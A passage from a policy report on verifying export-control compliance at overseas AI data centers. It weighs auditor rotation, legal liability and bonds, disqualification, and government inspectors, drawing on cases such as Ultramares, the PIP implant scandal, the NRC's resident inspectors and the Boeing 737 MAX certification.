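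They did find that companies announced more corrections of past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over, which could mean that the new partners were finding old mistakes.

Changing the whole firm was more disruptive. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to fault the audit in the first year after a switch, and Gipper and colleagues thought this was probably because the new firm didn't know the client. But most of these companies had chosen to switch, perhaps because they were already in trouble, so the result may not apply to scheduled changes.

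South African research cited in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) found the opposite of the Italian result. Changing the audit firm altered what auditors disclosed about their work, but changing the partner had no effect.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure audit quality differently. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta treated cautious accounts as a sign of a better audit. Horton and colleagues counted any unexplained amount against the auditor, whether it raised or lowered profits, so accounts that exaggerated a loss could score well in the first study and badly in the second. Detected fraud, which is what BIS cares about, is too rare to appear in most of these studies.

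The factory audits described earlier are closer to a data-center inspection. In those audits, a returning auditor found slightly fewer violations than a new team from the same firm. Since that difference came from changing the people within one firm, the rule at the example site should cover the staff who open servers and read customer files as well as the partner who signs.

Audit firms reduce the loss of knowledge by having the next partner "shadow" the current one before a handover. Gipper and colleagues found signs of this at large, complex clients. The example site's auditor could do the same for a few months. The new partner would get to know the site, but might also learn to skip the questions the old partner had stopped asking.

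### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

American officials considered firm rotation long before the PCAOB did. After the accounting fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, court-appointed monitor Richard Breeden required the company to change auditors every ten years, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Government Accountability Office to study a general rotation rule, and the office found no clear evidence of a benefit.

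In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for public comment on audit firm rotation. Its chair, Doty (2011), described rotation in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* as a counterweight to "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The board's paper also included a remark that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron if it had known in 1996 that a rival would take over the next year.

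Auditors, public companies and corporate directors almost unanimously opposed mandatory rotation, according to Weaver's *The Debate Continues Over Mandatory Auditor Rotation*. Since these groups would have borne the cost, their opposition is poor evidence about audit quality, but the PCAOB had little evidence to counter it. The House of Representatives voted against mandatory rotation in July 2013. In February 2014 PCAOB chair Doty told the SEC that the board had no active work on term limits (NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*).

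### What happened after the European reform

The European Union went the other way in the same year, with a 2014 regulation that limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company or other "public-interest entity". de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020) explain in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* that a country may allow 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it appoints a second auditor to work jointly with the first. After leaving, a firm normally cannot audit the company again for four years, and it has to give its successor a handover file. Even the basic ten-year limit is long. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade when the money turned out to be missing.

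Many Dutch companies changed auditors early because the Netherlands had planned a stricter, eight-year limit of its own. De Jong and colleagues examined the reports of listed Dutch companies for 2012 to 2016 and found that errors were more likely in first-year audits. Large, prestigious clients also received first-year discounts, which may have made the problem worse. Most of the people they surveyed, including auditors, still supported rotation.

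The reform was also meant to reduce the dominance of the four largest audit firms. The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) tracked 2,782 companies that had a single auditor in both 2015 and 2018. Only 549 had changed firms, partly because transitional rules gave many companies more time. Of those that switched, 360 moved from one of the big four to another, 103 left the big four for a smaller firm, and 86 moved from a smaller firm to one of the big four.

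Italy is a clearer case, because its limit was already decades old. Eleven of 100 leading listed companies changed auditors between 2016 and 2017, according to Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy*. All eleven moved from one big four firm to another. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) still described a market that a few firms dominate, with fewer auditors than before.

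### When only two or three firms can do the work

The market for data-center audits would probably be narrower still. A firm would need people who can inspect a large accelerator cluster and trace a customer's owners through several countries, and who hold any clearances the US and host governments require. There may be only two or three such firms, though nobody seems to have published a count.

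In theoretical work that Horton and colleagues cite, the economists Gietzmann and Sen found that the risk of collusion is highest in small markets where each client matters a great deal to its auditor. Rotation therefore has the most to offer in those markets, but they have hardly any other auditors to rotate to.

Suppose two firms alternate at the example site, serving three years each. The outgoing firm knows it can return after three years away if the operator still likes it. Three more years of profit at that point are worth about $560,000 today, discounted at 10% a year. At a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty needed in the auditor's final year is therefore about $11 million, not the zero in the table. The EU's four-year absence would only postpone the reward. A better rule would bar a firm from returning for as long as the licence lasts. Three firms serving five years each would cover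 15 years, which is probably longer than the chips will be in use.

Two firms that alternate as auditor may also go easy on each other's work, since each knows the other will later review its own. This is speculation for data centers, but Italian competition authorities found evidence in 2000 that the big audit firms had colluded on fees.

Auditors told the European Commission's researchers that rotation and restrictions on other services together left companies with fewer eligible firms. If one of three qualified firms has just finished its term at the example site and another designed its network, only the third is eligible, and it faces no competition on price. With so few firms to choose from, a drafter would do better to rotate the partner and inspection team within one firm and pay another firm for back-checks.

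### When the operator picks the next auditor

The best evidence that a term limit is not enough by itself comes from Gujarat. Plants there had to change audit firms after three years, a much shorter limit than Italy's or the EU's, but they chose each new auditor themselves, and false reports of compliance were still common.

An auditor that is about to leave one client still needs others. In its last year at the example site, a firm may be bidding for a five-year contract with another operator, worth $1.5 million in profit. If a strict final report would make the firm lose that contract, the penalty needed is again $30 million.

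Rotation can help an operator that wants a lenient auditor, because replacing a strict one on schedule doesn't look suspicious the way dismissing it mid-term does. Over 15 years, an operator gets five such opportunities if it must choose an auditor every three years, and three if it must choose every five. If operators continue to choose their own auditors, BIS should therefore prefer a longer single term with no early dismissal over frequent changes.

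If BIS or a lottery picks the successor, the operator can't use a scheduled change to find a more lenient firm. A term of about five years would then give each firm time to recover its first-year costs, and its inspection staff would change halfway through.

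## Making auditors liable for violations they miss

A term limit reduces the profit an auditor wants to protect, while legal liability raises L, the amount the auditor loses if someone exposes a false clean report. Anyone drafting a liability rule has to decide which failures deserve a penalty and who can collect it.

### False reports, careless work and bad luck

An auditor can miss a violation at the example site in different ways. It may sign a report it knows is false, or describe tests it never ran. It may carelessly skip a step that a competent auditor would take, such as asking the repair depot for serial numbers. Or it may do everything properly and still miss the violation by chance, since a random sample of 300 serial numbers usually misses a theft of 35 accelerators.

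A rule that penalized every miss would still reward careful auditors, since they miss less. But it would also make auditors bear the risk that an operator deceives them despite their care, and they would charge for that risk. Most legal systems tie the penalty to fault instead. After the Wirecard scandal, for example, Germany raised the cap on what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the cap for gross negligence.

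At the example site, a firm that issues a knowingly false or reckless report should pay a large penalty, and the person who signed it should lose their career. A firm that issues a careless report could pay a fixed sum, and one that misses a violation through bad luck could pay only for repeating the test.

### Why ordinary damages fit badly

Professionals normally pay for the losses their carelessness causes. If an auditor carelessly misses the sale of 350 accelerators, which a barred company then uses to train a military model, the loss falls on US national security, and a court could not easily put a price on it. The United States has no contract with the auditor. BIS would also struggle to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm, because the barred company might have bought chips from another smuggler. The operator does have a contract with the auditor, but it profited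 from the sale and would be unlikely to sue.

Fixing the sum an auditor owes in advance avoids these problems, because BIS would have to prove only the auditor's failure. US courts often refuse to enforce contract clauses that set damages to punish rather than to estimate a loss, so the sum would be safer in a regulation or statute than in the auditor's contract.

### Negligence claims by people who relied on the audit

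The leading American case on what auditors owe to outsiders involved Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. Its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified that Stern was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger by hand. The invoices for these sales had no shipping numbers, but nobody at Touche looked at them. Ultramares, a finance company, saw the certificate, lent Stern money and lost it.

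In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931), writing for New York's highest court, rejected a jury's award of $187,576 to Ultramares for the auditor Touche's negligence. Touche had given its client, Stern, 32 copies of the audit certificate without knowing who would see them. Cardozo wrote that holding auditors responsible to outsiders for carelessness would expose them to liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He held that auditors owe outsiders honesty, but not the care they owe their client.

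In *Ultramares*, Cardozo treated it as fraud to claim knowledge one doesn't have. Under that rule, an auditor who copied the operator's spreadsheet and certified that all 35,000 accelerators were present could be committing fraud even if it believed the spreadsheet. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes the passage where he distinguished such cases from an "honest blunder".

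Cardozo also kept an exception that suits export audits better. In an earlier case, a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The certificate was wrong and the buyer overpaid. The court held the weighers liable because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform that buyer. In 1985 New York's highest court turned this idea into a test for accountants, under which the auditor must know the purpose of its report, know that a particular party will rely on it, and have done something linking it to that party. Many other states make it somewhat easier for outsiders to recover.

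BIS could meet this test if the licence named BIS as the intended reader of the audit report and the auditor sent the report directly to BIS with a signed statement accepting that BIS would rely on it. The auditor would then owe BIS a duty of care, but BIS would still have to prove a financial loss.

### Securities law, false claims and export penalties

Three federal laws could reach an auditor without proof of harm to national security.

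Under securities law, if the operator's shares trade in New York, investors who lose money when a violation comes to light may be able to sue an auditor whose false statement they relied on. In most such cases they must prove that the auditor intended to deceive, or something close to it. Securities law is a poor fit for export audits because the investors it protects may have profited while the violation stayed hidden.

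The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can bring cases and keep a share of the proceeds. The act applied to the defense contractors with inaccurate self-assessments because the Pentagon was paying them. The example site's auditor bills the operator, so the act probably doesn't apply. If a pool of federal money paid the auditor, an invoice for a false audit could count as a false claim. The auditor's own staff would then have a financial reason to report it, which would raise p as well as L.

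The EAR fit best because they forbid false or misleading statements to BIS, made directly or through another person, and forbid helping others to break the rules. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 350 missing accelerators are worth $14 million, so the maximum could be $28 million. Someone who breaks the rules wilfully also risks up to 20 years in prison. An auditor that taught the operator to hide a customer would clearly have helped it break the rules, but one that only failed to find the customer would not clearly have done so.

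| Route | What the claimant must show | Could it reach a foreign auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, a close link to the auditor, and a financial loss | Only if a US court has jurisdiction over the firm, or under foreign law |
| Securities law | Usually a knowing or reckless falsehood | Only for shares traded in the United States |
| False Claims Act | A knowing or reckless false claim for federal money | Yes, if the firm's report leads to a federal payment |
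| EAR | A false statement to BIS, or help with a violation | Yes on paper, but BIS may be unable to collect |

Courts generally don't enforce another country's fines. A Malaysian audit firm with no American business could ignore a BIS penalty and lose little except future access to US goods. BIS could solve most of this problem by accepting reports only from firms that have agreed to the jurisdiction of US courts and placed money in a US bank. It should also plan around the usual five-year limit on bringing a case.

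### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The clearest example of liability for a certifier paid by its client comes from a medical scandal. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a CE mark to sell its breast implants in Europe. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German "notified body", which is a private organisation that European governments authorise to check products. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

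From October 2002, the French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with a silicone gel that it had not declared. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. It had sold almost a million defective implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had visited 13 times without reporting a breach of the rules. PIP had no money, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

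PIP had deleted its purchases of the undeclared gel from its records but left in its purchases of the approved gel, which collapsed after 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, records that PIP's staff hid the undeclared gel only when they knew an audit was coming. A surprise visit would have exposed it, and so would asking the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

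TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the company as a victim of the fraud, as the criminal courts also found, and argues that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not test the implants. In court, the company added that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials, held stocks and could cancel orders. That could explain a small shortfall, but it is a weak explanation for a year without any purchases. The auditors had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a routine audit.

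Courts disagreed for years about what TÜV Rheinland owed the women. German judges had found no liability in any case decided by 2015, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* describes one court's reasoning that notified bodies did not exist to protect patients and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked wrong.

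In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German patient's case. It held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must do whatever is necessary once they have evidence that a product may break the rules. The court also found that their role is to protect patients, and left each country to decide when notified bodies must pay damages. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the patient's claim.

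The French cases went back and forth:

- A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so that hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)).
- The Cour de cassation ordered a new trial of that case in October 2018. By then TÜV Rheinland already had to deposit €60 million for 20,000 women in a separate case, according to Medical Xpress (2018).
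- In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held it liable and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each of 13,456 women, or about €40 million. It turned away 6,205 others who had not proved that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)).
- In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) applied the EU ruling and also found fault, but only from September 2006, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

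In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of compensation to another court. The Aix judges had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the undeclared gel came later and the first audit that should have caught the discrepancy was in November 2004. The Paris judges had started too late, in 2006, when the gap in the purchase records was already visible. The dates matter because a certifier should pay only for harm that a careful audit could have prevented.

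According to a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the auditors noticed large, repeated departures from PIP's approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. This looks more like the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described than like bribery. The court also allowed claims from people outside the European Union and found the French subsidiary that had done the visits liable alongside the German company.

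French courts continued to hold the certifier liable in 2024, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026). On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court made the first final awards, to 371 women, most of them British. The news agency EFE reports that they will receive between €6,000 and €47,000 each and that their lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years.

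That was 21 years after the audit that should have exposed PIP. Discounted at 10% a year, a penalty that far off is worth about an eighth of its face value to the person deciding what to sign. The women needed compensation even if it came late, but BIS mainly needs deterrence, and slow lawsuits provide little. The European Union did not rely on lawsuits alone, and its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

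The gel records suggest a similar check of the example site's electricity use. The site uses about 100 megawatts for 35,000 accelerators, or nearly 3 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. If the operator had sold 5,000 accelerators but still claimed to run a full site, its electricity bills would show about 14 megawatts less than expected. Idle chips also use less power, so the gap alone wouldn't prove a sale, but an auditor who saw it and asked no questions would be in the same position as TÜV Rheinland in 2004.

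### Does liability make auditors stricter?

Studies of financial auditors have had mixed results. Lennox and Li (2012) studied British audit firms that became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets if a colleague's audit goes wrong, and found no evidence that audit quality or fees changed. In China, Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) found that partnerships whose partners risked their own assets were more likely to qualify their opinions than firms with limited liability. However, firms can choose their legal form, so this difference may exist because more cautious firms chose partnership.

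Changes in the law are better evidence. In 1995, Congress made it harder for investors to sue. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that auditors were less likely afterward to warn about companies that later went bankrupt, though the strong economy may have made auditors more optimistic. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) compared American states and found that auditors warned about troubled companies more often where the law made it easier for outsiders to sue.

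These results suggest that liability affects what auditors are willing to report. They are weaker evidence that it makes auditors investigate more thoroughly, since an auditor worried about being sued can issue a warning without doing any extra work. Data-center audits also lack the investors whose lawsuits make liability a credible threat.

### Could the example site's auditor post a bond?

The earlier formula calls for a penalty of $30 million at a 5% chance of exposure and $5 million at 30%. A small firm could not pay either amount, so BIS would want a guarantee beforehand. Under a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay BIS if the auditor fails in its duties, then recovers the money from the auditor. The table assumes the bond costs 2% of its value each year.

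| | 5% chance of exposure | 30% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bond needed | $30 million | $5 million |
| Yearly cost of the bond | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Audit fee that leaves the auditor $300,000 in profit | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |
| Fee per accelerator | $45.71 | $31.43 |

At the current fee, the larger bond would cost twice the auditor's profit, so no firm would accept it. The operator could easily afford the higher fee, but the auditor would still be risking 100 years of profit. Accepting would make sense only if the auditor put the chance of losing the bond through an honest mistake or an unfair decision below 1% a year. With the $5 million bond, it could tolerate up to 6%. A surety might also refuse to back such a small firm without collateral.

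A cheaper bond would be enough if BIS could still claim on it for old reports. It would cover the $6.6 million penalty calculated earlier for a five-year violation and cost about $132,000 a year. The bond would have to outlast the auditor's contract, because a company can hide a violation for years, as PIP hid its gel for more than seven.

Liability insurance is easier to buy but deters less, because the insurer bears the loss. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, so an insurer might refuse to pay for the worst reports. Allianz, which insured PIP, tried to cancel the policy because PIP had lied about the gel. An appeal court made Allianz compensate 29 women but capped its cover at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. One advantage of insurance is that an insurer may inspect the auditor's methods before setting a price.

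Neither a bond nor insurance would deter a bribe large enough to cover the auditor's loss, so deterrence has to come from the threat of prison for the individuals involved.

### When auditors leave or report everything

If liability is too heavy, the firms with the most to lose will leave first. Those that stay may have so few assets that they can escape liability through bankruptcy, so the threat affects them least. A large firm could also escape liability by giving the work to a subsidiary with almost no capital. BIS should therefore require parent companies to guarantee their subsidiaries' debts and, as the French court did, hold subcontractors liable for their own work.

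Auditors who stay may also protect themselves by reporting every trivial fault. Suppose ten of 100 sites are in violation. An auditor that catches eight of them and never accuses an honest site gives BIS eight reports of violations, all correct. If fear of liability leads it to flag half the honest sites as well, BIS gets 53 reports, and only 15% of them involve a real violation. BIS could soon start ignoring them, as Gujarat's pollution board did.

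BIS can discourage this by making auditors grade their findings and attach the evidence, and by counting false alarms against them in back-checks.

### Safe harbours for documented work

A safe harbour protects an auditor that can show it followed certain procedures. It would reassure honest firms that bad luck won't ruin them, which should lower the cost of a bond. It would also simplify disputes, since BIS and the auditor would argue about whether the auditor did the tests rather than what a reasonable auditor would have done.

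The danger is that the auditor does the listed tests and ignores everything else. TÜV Rheinland's defense was essentially that it had followed the procedure for a notified body. The EU court's ruling is a better model, because it treated performing the certifier's ordinary duties as enough only until the certifier saw warning signs.

For the example site, the protection could apply if the auditor did every required test, sent BIS the evidence and pursued every discrepancy it found. The licence could list some discrepancies that always require a surprise visit:

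- electricity use that doesn't fit the declared number of working accelerators
- a rise in the number of accelerators recorded as under repair
- a customer whose usage is far beyond its apparent means
- a gap in the access logs that the operator can't explain

An auditor that saw one of these and did nothing would lose the protection, even if it had completed every test. BIS would have to update the list because operators would learn what is on it.

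### Disqualification as the cheaper sanction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bar an auditor from future work without proving a loss, going to court or collecting money abroad. BIS says it already has this power over the labs that test chips bound for China, and can use it by sending an exporter a letter or posting a notice on its website. The Export Administration Regulations also let BIS exclude accountants and consultants who represent others before the agency, though an independent auditor could argue that it represents nobody.

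Disqualification deters only a firm with other work to lose. In the earlier calculation, an auditor with a 5% chance of exposure needed 20 other clients, each worth $1.5 million, to have a financial reason to stay honest. There may never be that many data centers like the example site for one firm to audit. At a 30% chance of exposure, the auditor would need only four other clients. A firm whose only client is the example site would risk only the profit it was lying to protect, so it would have little reason to stop lying.

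A modest bond can fill the gap. If the auditor has two other sites, disqualification would cost it $3 million. At a 30% chance of exposure, it would also need a $2 million bond, which would cost about $40,000 a year. At a 5% chance, the bond would have to be $27 million, so BIS would do better to spend money on back-checks than to demand a bigger bond.

If only a few firms are qualified, BIS may hesitate to remove one, as regulators have hesitated to do since Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. It can instead bar the partner and staff responsible, which penalizes the people who made the decision and keeps the firm in business. The bans should still apply if they change employers.

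BIS's power to remove testing labs "for any reason" would be risky if it applied to auditors. An official who had promoted the example site could remove an auditor who found a real violation there, and other auditors would then avoid unwelcome findings. BIS should have to give written reasons for removing an auditor, and the auditor should be able to appeal to someone outside the office that issued the licence.

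## Using government-employed inspectors

Bonds and bans deter an auditor only if someone finds out that its report was false. BIS could pay a rival firm to check the audit, or it could send its own staff, whose salaries don't depend on what they find at the example site. It could also do the whole audit itself. How much BIS should take on depends on how many inspectors it has, how well they work, and whether the government wants to hear bad news from them.

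### How BIS checks exported goods

BIS already inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks. It does a few checks before shipment, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and most afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. A specialist searches shipping records and intelligence reports for risky transactions and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually a BIS official with police experience posted to an embassy or consulate, then arranges a visit, looks at the goods and writes a trip report.

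The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address. An unfavorable rating should lead to an investigation, and an unverified one should put the company on an internal watch list. A company can't present an unfinished check as a pass, as Wirecard did with KPMG's report.

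Each check concerns one export transaction, and that suits a machine tool better than a data center full of rented chips.

### How many checks BIS can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, and export control officers did about 88% of the total. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei.

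That is about 135 checks per officer, or one every 1.6 working days, including travel and paperwork. At this pace the example site would get roughly a day of inspection. If two officials took 15 minutes to find each server, open it and photograph a serial number, they could check 30 accelerators in that time. If 350 of the site's 35,000 accelerators were missing, they would have a 26% chance of noticing.

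The budget of BIS's enforcement unit rose from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in fiscal year 2026, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). In July 2026 the head of BIS asked Congress for $301 million for fiscal year 2027, which would increase the unit's positions from 299 to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. Kessler (2026) told the House in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

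An agency head who wants money has a reason to say this, but the caseloads support him. By the bureau's own count, BIS field agents handle an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work handle 6 to 10. Its planning is also weak. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had not drawn up a long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

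The November 2026 rule adds to BIS's workload. Four of the five countries it singles out are in Southeast Asia, where BIS's only listed post in 2025 was in Singapore. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open how the government will measure success.

### What investigators found in the files

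The inspector general's audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of the 157 files the auditors reviewed, 111 (71%) lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Staff later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had approved ratings without seeing the photographs or invoices behind them.

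The 71% overstates the problem for checks in general, because the auditors picked every check with a bad rating and only 25 with a good one. But the bad ratings are the ones that should lead to action, and often they didn't:

- Of 38 unfavorable checks, seven never led to the required investigative lead.
- Of 94 unverified checks, 15 companies never went onto the watch list, and staff added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One took 706 days.
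- A company that BIS believed was in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer the officer. He recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, and nobody nominated it.

BIS replied that the visits worked, since almost 20% of the checks had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. That is a fair defense of the officers, who found problems, but the failures mostly came later, in offices in the United States. If an officer reported that 350 accelerators were missing from the example site, the operator might still receive its next shipment before anyone acted on the report.

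BIS also rejected a recommendation to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, because a fixed number might push staff to hurry. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets yearly targets. For data centers, BIS could avoid this dispute by setting the number of inspector-days per site instead of the number of visits.

The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports, found that BIS gave new officers no formal training for the job and that their handbook dated from 2016. None of the four officers interviewed for the study had overlapped with their predecessor. Police experience helps officers spot a liar, but it doesn't teach them to trace network cables or read usage logs. BIS would need to hire or borrow engineers for the example site.

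### Getting into the building

An export control officer has no police powers abroad and visits with the host government's agreement. BIS told the inspector general that the number of checks depends partly on access.

In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the company being checked could be added to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the check, at least while it still wants more chips.

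Four months also gives an operator time to hide a problem, for example by bringing back borrowed servers, or by closing a barred customer's account and deleting the logs. Before any chips ship, a drafter should therefore get the host government's written consent to a set number of unannounced visits. The licence should also stop shipments if officials are still waiting to be let in after, say, 48 hours.

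War can keep government inspectors away from a data center even when politics would allow a visit. Just Security reports that Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and an embassy might reasonably forbid its staff to go near one. A private auditor with people already living in the country may be the only one who can visit.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

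The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, keeps inspectors permanently on site. It began doing so in the late 1970s and extended the program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has usually posted at least two resident inspectors to each operating plant. They are federal employees who live nearby, watch routine work, and can walk into the control room at any hour. Specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection and security.

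Several rules protect them from depending on the plant:

- The NRC decides who goes where, and an inspector normally stays at one plant for no more than seven years.
- Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate.
- The plant must give them office space and immediate access to the site.
- Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

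The NRC bills each nuclear plant a little over $300 an hour for inspections, plus an annual fee of around $5 million per reactor. Congress requires the agency to recover nearly all its budget through these fees, apart from some excluded activities, but still sets the total each year. An inspector's salary doesn't depend on any one plant. The industry therefore funds the work without directly choosing, paying or dismissing the inspectors, much as in a central pool. BIS would need a similar law, since Congress has barred it from charging for licence applications.

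The fee still gives the industry some influence. Senator Pete Domenici later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened to cut the NRC's budget by about a third unless it became less adversarial, and the agency revised its inspection system soon afterwards. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another overhaul of the agency's rules and staffing, so some of the practices described here may not last.

Resident inspectors can also overlook visible problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC's review found that its inspectors had seen signs of the leak, such as acid deposits clogging filters, but had not followed them up. In late 2001 the agency had also let the plant postpone the inspection that would have exposed the damage.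 The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of a shutdown, even though nobody at the agency earned a fee from the owner.

For the example site, the main advantage of resident inspectors is that they are there on day 200 as well as on opening day. They would notice a truck leaving at night or a new tenant in a cage. It is less clear whether they would recognise a hidden Chinese parent company, because the evidence is in company registries, not in the building.

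### When Boeing's employees worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a program that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, paid and managed the employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf. Employees in this role had previously reported directly to FAA engineers. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

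Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. Two MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

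The FAA had delegated more to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A House committee that investigated the crashes published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which authorised employees knew of safety concerns that never reached the FAA.

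Delegation doesn't fully explain the FAA's failure to catch the problems with MCAS. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system, and a government engineer might have believed them too. But the FAA had so few of its own staff on the project that it was poorly placed to notice, and an agency that only reads other people's findings gradually loses the ability to test them.

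Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects and by protecting their right to talk to the agency directly. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Boeing's inspectors now know that FAA staff will soon look at aircraft from the same production line.

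BIS would repeat the FAA's mistake if it approved audit firms for 50 data centers and kept only a few people to read the reports. CMMC's government assessors, who can replace a private assessor's result with their own, are a better model.

### Do public inspections change behavior?

Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that they were certain to be audited. He then measured theft by sending engineers to dig up samples of the finished roads, price the materials and labor, and compare the total with what the village claimed to have spent.

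In villages with the usual chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Where an audit was certain, the share was roughly 20%. Having more villagers attend the meetings that oversaw the project made little difference on average.

The audits reduced theft by less than a third even though every village knew they were coming. Auditors could find a missing receipt more easily than prove a theft, so officials who stole could still escape punishment. Officials also adapted, and more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects. An operator that expected BIS to count its chips carefully might similarly stop smuggling them and rent them to barred customers instead.

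*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the study found no sign of lost jobs. The extra visits to factories in Gujarat had less effect, probably because the pollution board seldom imposed a costly penalty.

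### How public inspectors fail

Government inspectors don't have to worry about losing a client, as private auditors do, but they may hope to get a job at the company they inspect. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal inspector of offshore oil platforms had carried out four inspections of one company's platforms while negotiating a job there, and had found no violations. Others in the same office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events. BIS could bar its inspectors from working for an operator or its main customers for some years after an inspection, as the pool's rules would bar auditors.

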